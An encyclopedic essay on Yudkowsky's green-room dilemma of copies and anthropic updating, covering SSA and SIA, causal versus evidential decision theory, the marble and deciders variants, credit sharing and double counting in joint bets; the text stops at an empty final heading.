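# Outlawing Anthropics: Yudkowsky's dilemma of copies in green and red rooms

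## The problem and its arithmetic

The green-room dilemma is a thought experiment in decision theory and the theory of self-locating belief, or belief about who, where or when one is. Eliezer Yudkowsky presented it in *Outlawing Anthropics*, posted in September 2009 on LessWrong, a community blog about rationality. One person makes a plan and goes to sleep. Twenty copies of her wake up, and some of them have what looks like excellent evidence for breaking the plan, even though the planner knew beforehand that some copies would wake with that evidence.

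The experimenter's "coin" is a binary digit of pi, say the 256th, which the sleeper has never worked out. A 1 counts as heads and a 0 as tails. On heads, the experimenter makes eighteen copies in green rooms and two in red rooms; on tails, two in green and eighteen in red. Each copy sees only the colour of her own room. The experimenter then asks only the copies in green rooms whether to give $1 to each copy in a green room and take $3 from each copy in a red room. If all those asked say "Yes", the deal goes ahead for all twenty copies.

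A dollar stands for one unit of value, so gains and losses simply add up, and each copy cares about the other nineteen as much as about herself. A unanimous "Yes" is then worth

- on heads: 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = +$12
- on tails: 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52

and "No" is worth nothing either way.

Before she goes to sleep, the person's credence in heads (the probability she assigns to it) is 50%. She considers the policy "say Yes if you wake in a green room", a policy being a rule, chosen in advance, for what to do after each possible observation. Its ex ante value, the expected value by the probabilities she holds before the experiment, is

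0.5 × $12 + 0.5 × (−$52) = $6 − $26 = −$20.

So she wants her copies to refuse. Now take a copy who has woken in a green room. Many more copies see green on heads than on tails, so she raises her credence in heads to 90% and calculates again:

0.9 × $12 + 0.1 × (−$52) = $10.80 − $5.20 = +$5.60.

She says "Yes". Any credence in heads above 52/64, or 81.25%, would have been enough to tip her.

This is a case of dynamic inconsistency: the choice an agent wants her later self to make conflicts with the choice that later self makes. New evidence alone doesn't cause such a conflict, because a good plan already allows for what the agent may learn. The conflict disappears if the experimenter instead picks one copy at random and, if she is in a green room, lets her answer alone settle the deal for everybody. The chance of heads and a green-room pick is 45%, and the chance of tails and a green-room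 pick is 5%, so the policy "Yes if green" is worth 0.45 × $12 − 0.05 × $52 = +$2.80 beforehand. That is half of $5.60, because the experimenter picks a green-room copy half the time. Both values are positive, so the plan and the later choice agree. According to a reply in the comment thread *Actually… how is this an anthropic situation AT ALL?*, there would likewise be no paradox with one randomly chosen respondent. Under Yudkowsky's rules, somebody is always in a green room to say "Yes", so the $52 loss has a probability of 50% instead of 5%.

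The dilemma uses a digit of pi as a logical coin, an unknown mathematical fact that takes the place of a physical toss. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, a quantum coin lands both ways, in different branches. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that there would then be forty real copies, twenty per branch, and that an agent who cared about all of them would add up the harm and refuse. With a digit of pi, only one of the two populations exists, so the green-room copy has to decide how likely it is that hers is the good one.

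### Where the 90% comes from

The copy gets her 90% from Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis by the probability of the evidence on that hypothesis:

P(heads | green) = (0.5 × 18/20) / (0.5 × 18/20 + 0.5 × 2/20) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 90%.

The fractions 18/20 and 2/20 need some defence, because nobody drew lots to decide which room "she" would get. Twenty copies wake, all equally continuous with the person who fell asleep, and some of them were certain from the start to see green. Treating "I am in a green room" as having had an 18 in 20 chance, given heads, is an anthropic update, which is a change of credence based on facts about one's own existence or position.

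The self-sampling assumption (SSA) justifies it. In *Anthropic Bias*, Nick Bostrom (2002) states SSA as the rule that one should reason as if one were a random sample from all the observers in one's reference class, a chosen class of observers who actually exist. He supports it with a case much like the green rooms. A hundred prisoners sit in separate cells, ninety of them blue on the outside and ten red, and each prisoner must guess the colour of their own cell. Bostrom argues that each should guess blue, with 90% credence. If the prisoners share any other credence, a bookmaker can offer them bets on which they are certain to lose money as a group. He holds that the answer is the same whether a lottery put them in their cells or they have been there since birth.

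The main rival is the self-indication assumption (SIA). As Armstrong (2017) states it in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, an observer reasons as if she were picked at random from all the observers who might exist, which favours worlds with more of them. (Bostrom had used the name more narrowly, for the preference for populous worlds alone.) SSA weights worlds by the *share* of their observers who see what you see, while SIA weights them by the *number* who do. The two give the same answer in the green rooms because there are twenty copies either way. The odds of heads to tails are 18/20 to 2/20 by SSA and 18 to 2 by SIA, both of which are nine to one.

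SIA and SSA would yield different credences only if heads and tails produced different total numbers of copies. If tails produced two copies in green rooms and nobody else, SIA would still give heads 90%, but under SSA a copy would be certain to see green given tails, so her credence in heads would be 0.45/0.95, or about 47%. When the totals are equal, even the choice of reference class, a notorious weakness of SSA, mostly stops mattering. With a million bystanders added to the class in both worlds, the odds on heads would still be nine to one.

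The choice of reference class does matter if the class includes only observers who see exactly what you see. This is the minimal-reference-class rule, which *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) describes as updating only by ruling out worlds in which nobody makes the observation. Somebody wakes in a green room whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the rule excludes neither outcome and the odds stay even. A copy who follows it computes −$20, as the sleeper did. Yudkowsky thinks 50% and 90% are the only tenable answers. Followers of SSA and SIA both face the dilemma, so it bears on whether to make the anthropic update at all, rather than on which of the two is right.

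Bostrom has an argument that casts doubt on the 50% answer. If one possible observation would raise your credence in a hypothesis, the alternative must lower it, or your credences are incoherent. With Yudkowsky's numbers, a copy who says 50% after seeing either color is coherent. But if heads instead gave twenty green rooms and no red ones, with tails unchanged, a red room would prove tails. A copy who gave heads 50% before seeing her room would then have to go above 50% on seeing green, but the minimal rule keeps her at 50%. It would be odd if twenty green rooms out of twenty were evidence for heads but eighteen out of twenty were not.

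### Selfish copies and paperclips

The dilemma depends on the copies being altruistic. A purely selfish copy in a green room gains $1 if the deal goes ahead, whichever way the digit of pi turned out, so she would say "Yes" whether her credence in heads was 90% or 1%. The sleeper could still object, because for all she knows she will wake in a red room and pay for it, but they would then be disagreeing about whose money counts. Such disagreements are common and can be explained without a theory of probability. Armstrong makes a similar point about selfish copies. They state their preferences in the same words ("everything to me!") but want different things, so he exempts them from the demand that an agent's earlier and later choices agree.

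Yudkowsky's reason for the stipulation is that an agent who cared about her future but not about her copies would tend to change herself before the copying so that the copies cared about each other. Armstrong separates altruists who add up everyone's welfare from altruists who average it. The two bet differently in other problems, but not here, because there are twenty copies in either case and averaging only divides everything by twenty. The policy is then worth −$1 beforehand and +$0.28 to the copy in the green room, with the same signs as before.

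A second version does away with welfare altogether. The agent is now a paperclip maximizer, which wants there to be as many paperclips as possible and cares about nothing else. The experimenter offers everyone in a green room this bet: create one paperclip if the digit came up heads, destroy three if it came up tails. If the answers differ, the experimenter destroys five. The sums are shorter:

- before the experiment: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−3) = −1 paperclip
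- after waking in a green room: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = +0.6 paperclips

The conflict persists in the paperclip version. Yudkowsky had first suspected that the dollar version counted the green-room copies twice, once in the credence (there are more of them on heads, so I am probably in the heads world) and again in the payoff (there are more of them on heads, so more of them get paid). In the paperclip version, heads is worth one paperclip whether there are eighteen copies or eighteen thousand. Selfishness is also ruled out, since all the copies want the same paperclips. So the flaw in the second calculation, whatever it is, isn't that the payoffs grow with the number of copies.

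### The argument against updating

A green-room copy can't bring about the deal by herself, so her expected-value calculation depends on what she assumes about the others, and the two main theories of rational choice treat their choices differently. Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act doesn't cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would give her the best expected outcome if she learned she had performed it. It therefore also counts what the act indicates about things it doesn't cause, such as the choices of people who think as she does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* illustrates the difference with a Prisoner's Dilemma between psychological twins. Each twin does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both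 defect. EDT recommends cooperating because it is good evidence that the other twin cooperates too, while CDT recommends defecting because cooperating has no effect on what the other twin does.

An EDT copy in a green room is in effect choosing between "we all say Yes" and "we all say No", and with 90% credence in heads she picks "Yes". A CDT copy treats the others' answers as fixed. If she expects them to say "Yes", her own "Yes" completes the deal and is worth $5.60 in expectation. If she expects "No", her answer changes nothing. Yudkowsky suggests getting such agents to coordinate with a rule that everyone loses $50 if the answers conflict, and says he declines to be responsible for them if they still can't. The five paperclips serve the same purpose.

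With this in place his argument needs four premises.

1. A copy who wakes in a green room should have 90% credence in heads.
2. All the green-room copies answer alike, and each of them can rely on this when she chooses.
3. Each copy gives her answer full credit for the outcome: the whole +$12 or −$52, or the whole paperclip, and not some fraction of it.
4. A rational agent's plan and her later choice should agree.

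The first three premises imply that the copy says "Yes". The sleeper, calculating with even odds, wants "No", which contradicts the fourth. At least one premise must therefore be false, and Yudkowsky rejects the first. An agent who updates on anthropic evidence can foresee this conflict, so before the experiment she would prefer copies who don't update. He concludes that such agents, if they can alter themselves, "will self-modify not to update probabilities on anthropic evidence". He takes this to hold whatever the agent wants, since the paperclip maximizer is in the same position as the altruist.

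The fourth premise is more open to dispute than it looks. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, discuss it in connection with Newcomb's problem, in which a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if it has predicted that the agent will leave a visible $1,000 alone. Anyone planning ahead would commit to leaving the $1,000, but once the boxes are in place, causal decision theory (CDT) recommends taking it. Some causal decision theorists accept this conflict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can grant that it is rational to cultivate a disposition to leave the money but irrational to actually leave it. They could presumably also accept a copy breaking the sleeper's plan.

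Yudkowsky's argument gives the sleeper a reason to stop her copies acting on their 90% credence, but it doesn't show that 90% is the wrong number. She wants them to say "No", and she could get that without changing their credence, for instance with a binding promise or money in escrow, two of the devices Armstrong mentions for holding a later self to a plan. A copy bound in this way could say "No" and still think it 90% likely that she was turning down a good deal.

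Yudkowsky found arguments from this sort of inconsistency "pretty damned compelling", and at first he thought abandoning anthropic reasoning would be no great loss, since its talk of observers and reference classes was already so confused. But it troubled him that without it he saw no way to deny that he was a Boltzmann brain, a mind produced by a random fluctuation, complete with false memories. Bostrom had suggested to him in conversation that each copy should claim only a share of the credit for the outcome, which would keep the update but mean giving up the third premise. Yudkowsky's first reaction was "Ewwww". He added a note to the post saying that a commenter called Psy-Kosh had restated the problem without any copies.

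## The same problem without copies

Psy-Kosh replaced the copies with twenty ordinary people and the rooms with marbles. The twenty may meet first and agree on a plan. The experimenter has one bucket with eighteen green marbles and two red ones, and another with the numbers reversed. A logical coin, already flipped, determines which bucket he brings out. Each person draws a marble without looking and keeps it, until all twenty are gone. Nobody sees anyone else's marble. The experimenter then offers everyone with a green marble the same deal as in the green rooms. The expected value of accepting is again −$20 when the group makes its plan and +$5.60 for someone looking at a green marble.

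At first, Yudkowsky read a "they" in the comment as singular and thought that only one person drew a marble, in which case there would be no paradox. After Psy-Kosh explained that all twenty people draw, Yudkowsky called the comment an "extremely good point" and agreed that anyone who draws green should be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green.

This was a large concession, because in the green rooms someone could resist the 90% on the grounds that no lottery had decided which copy "she" would be. Here people draw marbles from a bucket. Tony, the twentieth person, has an 18 in 20 chance of drawing green from the mostly green bucket and a 2 in 20 chance from the other, so his marble is evidence about the bucket for anybody who hears of it, including people outside the experiment. Denying that a green marble makes the odds nine to one for the mostly green bucket means denying Bayes'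 rule for a draw from an urn, one of its most ordinary uses.

Only the minimal-reference-class rule escaped the dilemma with copies, by keeping their probability of mostly green at 50%. With marbles, it gives Tony 90%, so the dilemma returns. His observation is "I am Tony and my marble is green", and nobody makes that observation in a world where Tony drew red. Discarding those worlds removes a tenth of the mostly green cases and nine tenths of the mostly red ones, which leaves odds of nine to one in favor of mostly green.

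Psy-Kosh concluded that if the clash between plan and choice is a reason to stop updating on anthropic evidence, it is equally a reason to stop updating on evidence in general, at least where the uncertainty is about a logical fact. The restriction to logical facts seems unnecessary, because an ordinary coin gives the same sums if we ignore quantum branches. Psy-Kosh agreed when another commenter remarked that the logical coin made no difference.

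The marble version also rules out two explanations that readers had offered under Yudkowsky's post, because it produces the conflict in an experiment anyone could run with twenty people and two buckets of marbles. One reader had blamed anthropic reasoning for treating consciousness as something fundamental. Another had wondered whether the paradox showed that the copying technology couldn't exist.

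### Ten people and a donation

A LessWrong writer called cousin_it later posted a simpler version as a puzzle, the deciders problem. Ten people who all want to help children in Africa go into separate rooms, and the experimenter flips a coin. On heads he makes one of them, chosen at random, a "decider"; on tails he makes nine of them deciders. He tells each person their own status and nobody else's, and asks each decider to say "yea" or "nay". He then gives money to a charity:

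- on heads, $100 if the one decider says "yea" and $700 if the answer is "nay"
- on tails, $1,000 if all nine say "yea", $700 if all nine say "nay", and nothing if they disagree

Tails is now the outcome with many people in the deciding position, where heads was before. If the ten agree beforehand that every decider will say "yea", the expected donation is

0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550,

and "nay" brings in $700 for certain, so they should agree on "nay". Then one of them hears "you are a decider". That was nine times as likely on tails as on heads, so her credence in tails rises to 90% and she calculates

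0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

Now "yea" looks better. Any credence in tails above two thirds would have been enough.

According to cousin_it, only one answer can be right, and he asked which it was and why. He didn't accept "nay" on the grounds of consistency or updateless decision theory (UDT) unless the reply also found the mistake in the calculation that gives $910. UDT is Wei Dai's theory that an agent should follow the policy that is best by the prior, without updating on observations. The puzzle involves no copying, amnesia or predictors, and cousin_it couldn't see why standard decision theory should fail without them.

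Someone who hears "you are not a decider" also updates, to 90% on heads, and values a "yea" from the others at 0.1 × $1,000 + 0.9 × $100 = $190. Each person has an even chance of hearing either message, and the average of $910 and $190 is $550, the value they all started with. So their beliefs move as they should, but the experimenter consults only people whose beliefs have moved towards "yea".

Suppose one person, picked in advance, decides the donation alone after hearing either message. She would say "yea" if told she was a decider and "nay" otherwise. Before she hears the message, the expected donation is ($910 + $700)/2 = $805, more than the $700 from always saying "nay". The message is useful to her because she can act on it whichever one she hears, which nobody in the deciders problem can do.

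### Whether it is anthropic after all

Some readers thought that cousin_it's version still involved anthropics. One argued that an agent with no decision to make doesn't exist as far as decision theory is concerned, so hearing that you are not a decider is equivalent to dying. On this view, "I am a decider" is much the same sort of evidence as "I exist".

The comparison is partly right, since in both cases a filter ensures that everyone who faces the question has evidence on the same side. But the non-deciders are alive and have a well-founded opinion about the coin. If each of them were given a small private bet on it, they would have a decision to make too, and the deciders' situation would be unchanged. Everyone exists in Yudkowsky's original as well, where the copies in red rooms are awake and losing $3 each.

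Another reader proposed a different definition, under which a problem is anthropic if a decision procedure has to work out where else procedures correlated with it are running. The deciders problem would qualify if the deciders think alike, and the reader predicted that it would be no easier to solve than the version with copies. This may well be a better definition than one that mentions observers, but it concerns how people's choices are correlated and gives no reason to doubt the 90%. If "anthropic" also covers the marbles, then outlawing anthropic updates means that Tony is not allowed to infer anything about the bucket from the marble in his hand.

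### "I drew green" and "someone drew green"

A reader of Psy-Kosh's comment reached 50% by another route. For a group making a plan, the reader argued, the relevant chance of green is the chance that *somebody* draws a green marble, and this is 100% with either bucket. Put that into Bayes' rule and nothing moves:

P(heads | someone drew green) = (0.5 × 1) / (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1) = 50%.

In December 2023 Ape in the coat, another pseudonymous LessWrong writer, used this distinction to give a full explanation of the paradox. "I see green" raises the probability of heads to 90%, but "someone sees green" was certain from the start and leaves it at 50%. Someone always sees green, and whoever does decides on the deal, so the 50% is the relevant probability for that decision. A "Decider" is defined as a person who sees green, and so learns nothing from seeing it. Tony could have seen red and only happens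 to be a Decider this time. The paradox comes from using Tony's probability to answer a question about Deciders.

In an example adapted from the discussion of cousin_it's puzzle, each person is behind a door, the deciders hold rocks, and an outsider chooses between "yea" and "nay". If the outsider opens a door at random and finds someone with a rock, tails is 90% likely and "yea" is worth $910. If a host who knows where the rocks are always opens a door with a rock behind it, seeing the rock gives the outsider no evidence about the coin, and "yea" is worth $550. Tony's difficulty is that he fits both cases. He might not have been a decider, so he is like someone found behind a randomly opened door, but the experimenter consults only deciders, so he is also like someone the host chose because they had a rock.

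Ape in the coat's test keeps the joint bet, which has a single outcome for everyone, and adds a private one in which each of the twenty people guesses the coin, winning $10 if right and losing $10 if wrong. If they all guess by the colour they see, eighteen are right and two are wrong whichever way the coin landed, and the group gains $160. Saying "No" to the joint bet keeps the $160, and saying "Yes" cuts it to $140 on average. If they ignore their colours, they gain nothing on average from the private guesses. Ape in the coat concludes that a person needs two credences, 90% for the private guess and 50% for the joint bet. But someone with a single credence of 90% who had promised to refuse the joint bet, and kept the promise, would do equally well, so the test supports guessing by colour and refusing the joint bet but doesn't show that anyone needs two credences.

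The statistician Radford Neal (2023), in *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, objected that this abandons standard probability theory, since one person would hold two probabilities for the same event and switch between them depending on the decision. Ape in the coat answered that "this person sees green" and "any person sees green" are different events and may have different probabilities. The events are different, but the 90% and the 50% are both probabilities of *heads*. Tony knows that he drew green, which implies that someone did, so conditioning on everything he knows gives 90%. The 50% is right for somebody who knows only that someone drew green.

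A smaller case from the same thread shows why a person holding a green marble can't put the probability of heads at 50%. Two people each draw one of two marbles. One marble is certainly green, and the other is green if a coin lands heads and red if it lands tails. Drawing red proves tails, and drawing green should raise the probability of heads to two thirds. If drawing green left it at 50%, a person about to draw would have a one in four chance of her credence in heads falling to zero and a three in four chance of it staying at 50%. Her expected credence would then be 37.5%, so she could lower her credence now just by thinking ahead. The reader who invented the case still thought that the two people should use 50% when planning how green-holders vote. Psy-Kosh replied that an odd payoff rule could change what a green-holder ought to do, but not what she ought to believe. By the end, the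 reader and Psy-Kosh more or less agreed.

The 50% is best understood as a weight for judging a plan. In a thousand rounds of the deciders problem, half of them heads, 4,500 of the 5,000 deciders would be in tails rounds, so a decider who guesses tails is right 90% of the time. But the charity gets one donation per round, and only half of the rounds are tails, so anyone choosing a rule for all the rounds should count rounds rather than deciders.

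The distinction between the two events identifies the right weights for the plan, but it largely restates the answer when applied to Tony after he has looked at his marble. He isn't choosing a rule for a thousand rounds, and he knows something the planners didn't. Telling him to go by "someone drew green" amounts to telling him to choose as he would have before he looked. That may be good advice, but it is UDT's advice, and cousin_it had asked for more. The distinction also doesn't address the other assumption behind the $910, that one decider's "yea" brings in the whole $1,000.

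A LessWrong writer called dadadarren accepts the 90% and tries instead to remove the conflict. In *The Perspective-based Explanation to the Reflective Inconsistency Paradox* (2024), he bases all his own decisions on that probability, but argues that the plan wasn't his decision because it was an agreement everyone reached by reasoning objectively. If so, the plan and the later choice belong to different parties and needn't match. But Tony didn't need the meeting. He wants what the others want, and could have worked out the −$20 by himself that morning. If he says "Yes" in the afternoon, he goes against his own earlier judgement as well as the group's.

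### Balls in place of observers

Burock (2025), in *The Anthropocentric Bias of Anthropic Reasoning*, makes a point close to Psy-Kosh's without discussing the green rooms. He argues against the idea that observers need their own rules of inference, such as SSA. In a stock example for SSA, three people receive emeralds in an early century and five thousand do in a later one. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. SSA gives the later century a probability of 5,000/5,003. Burock replaces the people with two groups of green balls, three in one and five thousand in the other, and gives you a ball without telling you which group it came from. The intuition and the fraction are the same, so the inference doesn't depend on whether the things counted are observers.

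He argues that such puzzles are hard because nobody specifies how the selection happened. Suppose one box holds one marble and another holds a hundred. If someone picks a box by a fair coin toss and shows you a marble from it, you learn nothing about which box it came from. If they pick at random from all 101 marbles, the one you see very probably came from the fuller box. What you knew in advance matters too. If you were sure to find yourself in a red jacket whatever happened, the red jacket isn't evidence, but it may be if you were promised only a jacket. Tony's position fits this well, because everyone knew that there would be green marbles, but nobody knew that Tony would get one.

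Burock emphasizes selection, and only the marble version of the dilemma involves a physical draw. Someone could therefore accept Tony's 90% and still insist on 50% for the copies. Burock gives that position some support by arguing that truly indistinguishable observers, like indistinguishable marbles, count as a single outcome however many there are. This is hard to believe about marbles, since a random draw from a bucket of eighteen identical green marbles and two red ones gives green nine times in ten. It is easier to defend for copies, whom nobody draws. But it wouldn't support Yudkowsky's original argument. Tony faces the same conflict between plan and choice even though his 90% is correct, so the conflict can't show that a copy's 90% is wrong.

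## Where the calculation goes wrong: credit, correlation and counting twice

If Tony is right to be 90% confident that the bucket is mostly green, any mistake must be in the step from 90% to a gain of 0.6 paperclips. That step relies on Yudkowsky's premises that everyone with a green marble answers alike and that each of them gives her own answer full credit for the outcome.

### Sharing the credit

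Bostrom's suggestion was to give up full credit. On heads, eighteen copies bring about one paperclip together, so each claims an eighteenth of it. On tails, two copies destroy three, so each takes half the blame. A copy with 90% credence in heads then calculates

0.9 × (1/18) × 1 − 0.1 × (1/2) × 3 = 0.05 − 0.15 = −0.10

and says "No", as the planner wanted. This doesn't depend on the particular numbers. Let a world have prior probability p and g green rooms, and let V be the value there of a unanimous "Yes". Updating on green multiplies p by g and divides it by G, the expected number of green rooms, so that the probabilities add up to one. Sharing the credit divides V by g, and the two g's cancel:

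sum of (p × g / G) × (V / g) = (sum of p × V) / G.

The right-hand side is the ex ante value divided by G. Here G is 10, so −1 paperclip becomes −0.10, and −$20 in the dollar version becomes −$2. Dividing by G never changes the sign, so a copy who shares the credit always agrees with the plan about a joint bet.

The cancellation requires credences proportional to the number of green rooms, which SIA gives in general and SSA gives only when the worlds have equal populations. Take the variant in which tails produces two copies in green rooms and nobody else. A follower of SSA who shares the credit would give tails ten times the weight of heads, although the prior odds are even. She would turn down a bet that creates three paperclips on heads and destroys one on tails, although its expected value before the coin toss is +1 paperclip.

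It also matters who gets a share. A LessWrong commenter devised a case with four equally likely results: either three copies wake, in rooms 1, 2 and 3, or a single copy wakes in one of those rooms. A sign in each room names one of the other two rooms at random ("This is not Room 2"). The copies must all choose the same coupon for charity, either

- $12 if three copies woke and nothing otherwise, worth $3.00 beforehand, or
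- $6 if three copies woke and $2.40 otherwise, worth $3.30 beforehand.

By SIA, each copy is 50% confident that three woke. If she splits the credit three ways in that case, the coupons are worth $2.00 and $2.20 to her, and she chooses as planned. If she splits the credit only with copies who read the same sign, the coupons are worth $4.50 and $3.45, and she chooses the wrong one. So she has to share credit with everyone whose answer helps to settle the bet, including those whose evidence differs from hers.

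One argument for the rule, besides its giving the right answer, is that if eighteen copies each claim a whole paperclip, they claim eighteen paperclips when there is only one. Armstrong offered another argument in a LessWrong discussion with the commenter who devised the coupon case. The commenter had objected that decision theory is about achieving goals, not avoiding blame, and that if an agent may rescale the value of each world, her probabilities no longer determine what she should do. Armstrong replied with the example of a policy that takes effect only if ten people all vote for it. If each vote instead enacted a tenth of the policy, and everyone voted the same way, it is hard to see what would change. The commenter found this intuitively reasonable, but replied that the credit should then be divided among everyone who takes part in the linked decision, not just among copies who can't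 tell themselves apart.

The objection about goals and blame has some force when the other answers are already in. Suppose a copy learns that the coin came up heads, that the other seventeen have said "Yes", and that her own "Yes" will use up half a paperclip. Her "Yes" would make one paperclip, for a net gain of half, but she will refuse if she credits herself with only an eighteenth of it. If all eighteen copies each had to use up half a paperclip, though, they would use nine to make one, and each would be right to weigh her half against an eighteenth. Sharing the credit therefore makes sense for someone choosing on behalf of the whole group, but we need a further reason to think that she is. Armstrong argued in his report *Anthropics* (2016, first issued in 2012) that writers on these problems overemphasise anthropic probabilities and neglect whether the copies regard their decisions as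 linked.

### What one "Yes" does

A causal decision theorist doesn't regard her answer as settling anyone else's. In the paperclip version, where a split vote destroys five paperclips, her expected results are

| | She says "Yes" | She says "No" |
|---|---|---|
| All the others say "Yes" | +0.6 | −5 |
| All the others say "No" | −5 | 0 |

Both unanimous patterns are stable, since no copy can do better by changing only her own answer. Judged beforehand, however, "everyone says Yes" is worth −1 and "everyone says No" is worth 0. If the copies expect each other to say "Yes", each has a good reason to say it too, and they end up with the worse pattern.

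The penalty isn't what keeps them there. Remove it, so that one refusal simply cancels the bet, and go back to the marbles. Suppose nineteen people will say "Yes" if they draw green and Tony will refuse. Nine times out of ten when Tony has a green marble, the bucket is mostly green and the bet would have paid off, so he mostly cancels good bets. The bets that survive are the ones where he drew red, and the group's ex ante value falls from −1 to

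0.05 × 1 − 0.45 × 3 = −1.30.

With two people committed to refusing, it is about −1.21, and with three, −1.07. It doesn't get better than if nobody had refused until a fourth person commits, which raises it to −0.95. So Tony's +0.6 is a correct estimate of what his own "Yes" adds when the others accept, but it would be a mistake to treat it as the value of everyone accepting.

The same 0.6 appears in the ex ante calculation. If every copy says "Yes" with probability q, the plan is worth 0.5q¹⁸ − 1.5q² paperclips. At q = 1 the slope is 9 − 3 = +6, which is 0.6 times the expected number of green rooms. The copies would do best at q = 0, but a small decrease from q = 1 lowers the plan's value.

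Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, had found a similar conflict for an absent-minded driver. He wants the second exit on a highway, but he can't tell the two exits apart or remember whether he has passed one. The first exit is worth 0, the second 4, and driving past both 1. His best plan is to leave with probability 1/3 at any exit he comes to, which gives an expected value of 4/3. When he reaches an exit, he should be 60% confident that it is the first. If he holds fixed what he does at the other one, leaving and driving on are both worth 8/5, so he has no reason to abandon the plan. If he instead assumes that whatever he does now he also does at the other exit, the only stable plan is to leave with probability 5/9, which has an expected value of about 1.19 when calculated before he sets out.

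Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the first result is general. A plan that is best beforehand is always stable for an agent who holds her other choices fixed and weights each situation by how often she would be in it. Choosing this way amounts to CDT with SIA-type credences. But a stable plan need not be best. In *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023) give an example where a stable strategy earns nothing and the best earns 1.25. They show that the stable strategies are exactly those that meet the first-order conditions for a maximum of ex ante value, which a poor strategy can also meet. Their agent is one person who forgets, but Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues note in *Imperfect-Recall Games* that the same mathematics can describe a team with common goals and little communication, such as Tony's.

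Cooper and colleagues extend the result to Newcomb's problem by supposing that the agent might be a simulation the predictor is running. If she gives that a 50% chance, leaving the $1,000 has the higher expected value even under CDT, by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. The extension requires the predictor's behaviour to vary continuously with the agent's policy. They show that in some cases where it jumps, no reasonable self-locating credences give the result. A stable policy can also be a bad one. In one of their examples, a Prisoner's Dilemma between twins, the stable policies are to cooperate never, about 36% of the time or about 88% of the time. Cooperating about 88% of the time is the best policy available, and cooperating about 36% of the time is the worst.

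Conitzer (2015), in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?*, weakens Yudkowsky's inference from a bad result to a bad credence by describing a game in which the result is bad but the credences are beyond dispute. Someone wakes on three days, remembering nothing of the other awakenings, and presses Left or Right each time. She receives $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if twice and $100 if three times. Suppose she is sure that her other two presses match each other. If both are Left, pressing Right now raises her payment from $200 to $300, and if both are Right, it raises her payment from nothing to $100. A causal decision theorist therefore presses Right every day and receives $100, although pressing Left every day would have earned $200.

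Conitzer then adds a biased coin, which gives the player a 99% chance of playing this game and a 1% chance of simply getting $100 for each Left. If she mistakenly believed the odds were reversed, she would press Left and earn more. On Yudkowsky's reasoning, she should want her later selves to make this mistake, but nobody would conclude that the coin's bias was actually reversed.

One could instead judge credences by their accuracy. Schwarz (2025) does this for the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which someone wakes once if a coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, with no memory of the first awakening. He asks which way of updating would make her beliefs most accurate in expectation. In the green rooms, however, the answer depends on how we combine the copies' errors. A credence of 90% has the lowest expected squared error if we add up the errors of all the green-room copies, but 50% does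 if we average them within each world. In *Dynamic Rationality and Disproportionate Belief*, Schwarz (2025) also argues that avoiding foreseeable betting losses is relevant to what one should believe. If he is right, Conitzer's game is a reason to use betting arguments carefully rather than give them up.

### Counting the copies twice

For an evidential decision theorist, +0.6 is the value of everyone's "Yes", because she treats her own as evidence of the rest. Her mistake is easier to see with separate bets. Offer each green-room copy a bet of her own, which gains one paperclip on heads and loses L on tails, whatever the other copies answer. The plan "accept if green" is worth

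0.5 × 18 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 × L = 9 − L,

so the copies should accept when L is below 9. A CDT copy with 90% credence considers only her own bet, 0.9 − 0.1L, and has the same limit. An EDT copy with 90% credence expects all the green-room copies to do as she does, and calculates

0.9 × 18 × 1 − 0.1 × 2 × L = 16.2 − 0.2L,

which is positive up to L = 81. With L = 20 she sees a gain of 12.2 paperclips in a policy that loses 11 on average. She has counted the green rooms once in her credence and again in the number of bets.

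The table gives the largest loss on tails that each reasoner would accept for a gain of one on heads. For the joint bet, the CDT figures apply to a copy that expects the others to say "Yes".

| | One joint bet | Separate bets |
|---|---|---|
| The plan made beforehand | 1 | 9 |
| CDT with 90% credence | 9 | 9 |
| EDT with 90% credence | 9 | 81 |
| CDT with 50% credence | 1 | 1 |
| EDT with 50% credence | 1 | 9 |

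EDT with 90% credence is too generous by a factor of nine in both columns. This also explains why Yudkowsky couldn't remove the conflict by switching to paperclips. In a joint bet for one paperclip, the number of green rooms shouldn't count at all, but the EDT copy counts it once. CDT with 90% credence does well on separate bets. More generally, Conitzer proves that CDT with SIA-type credences maximises ex ante value if each choice adds its own amount to the total and doesn't affect later situations.

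Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, found the same double counting in a case where the number of observers is fixed. You give a mathematical statement X a 50% chance of being true. A calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true, and someone offers you a bet that wins $1 if X is true and loses $1,000 if it is false. At 99% credence this is a terrible bet. But suppose the universe is so large that N copies of you face the same choice, each with her own calculator, and you care about their total winnings. If X is true, 0.99N copies have seen "true", and if it is false, 0.01N have. An EDT agent who has updated to 99% calculates

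0.99 × 0.99N × $1 − 0.01 × 0.01N × $1,000 = about $0.88N

and accepts. She would go as far as odds of 99 × 99 to 1, or 99.99%, just as the green-room copy's nine to one became 81 to one.

Christiano thinks that adding up over the copies is part of EDT, so he avoids the double counting by having the agent start from her prior credence. Anthony DiGiovanni, who wrote *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, rejects that remedy. One commenter thought the agent should take the bet, because the number of copies who bet along with her is a real effect of her choice. The commenter also pointed out that the double counting vanishes if each copy bets for or against X according to what her own calculator displays. Then 99% of the copies win and 1% lose whether X is true or false, and at these stakes the copies lose an average of about $9 each. So EDT's recommendation depends on which other copies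 the agent's choice is evidence about.

### Bets that are certain to lose

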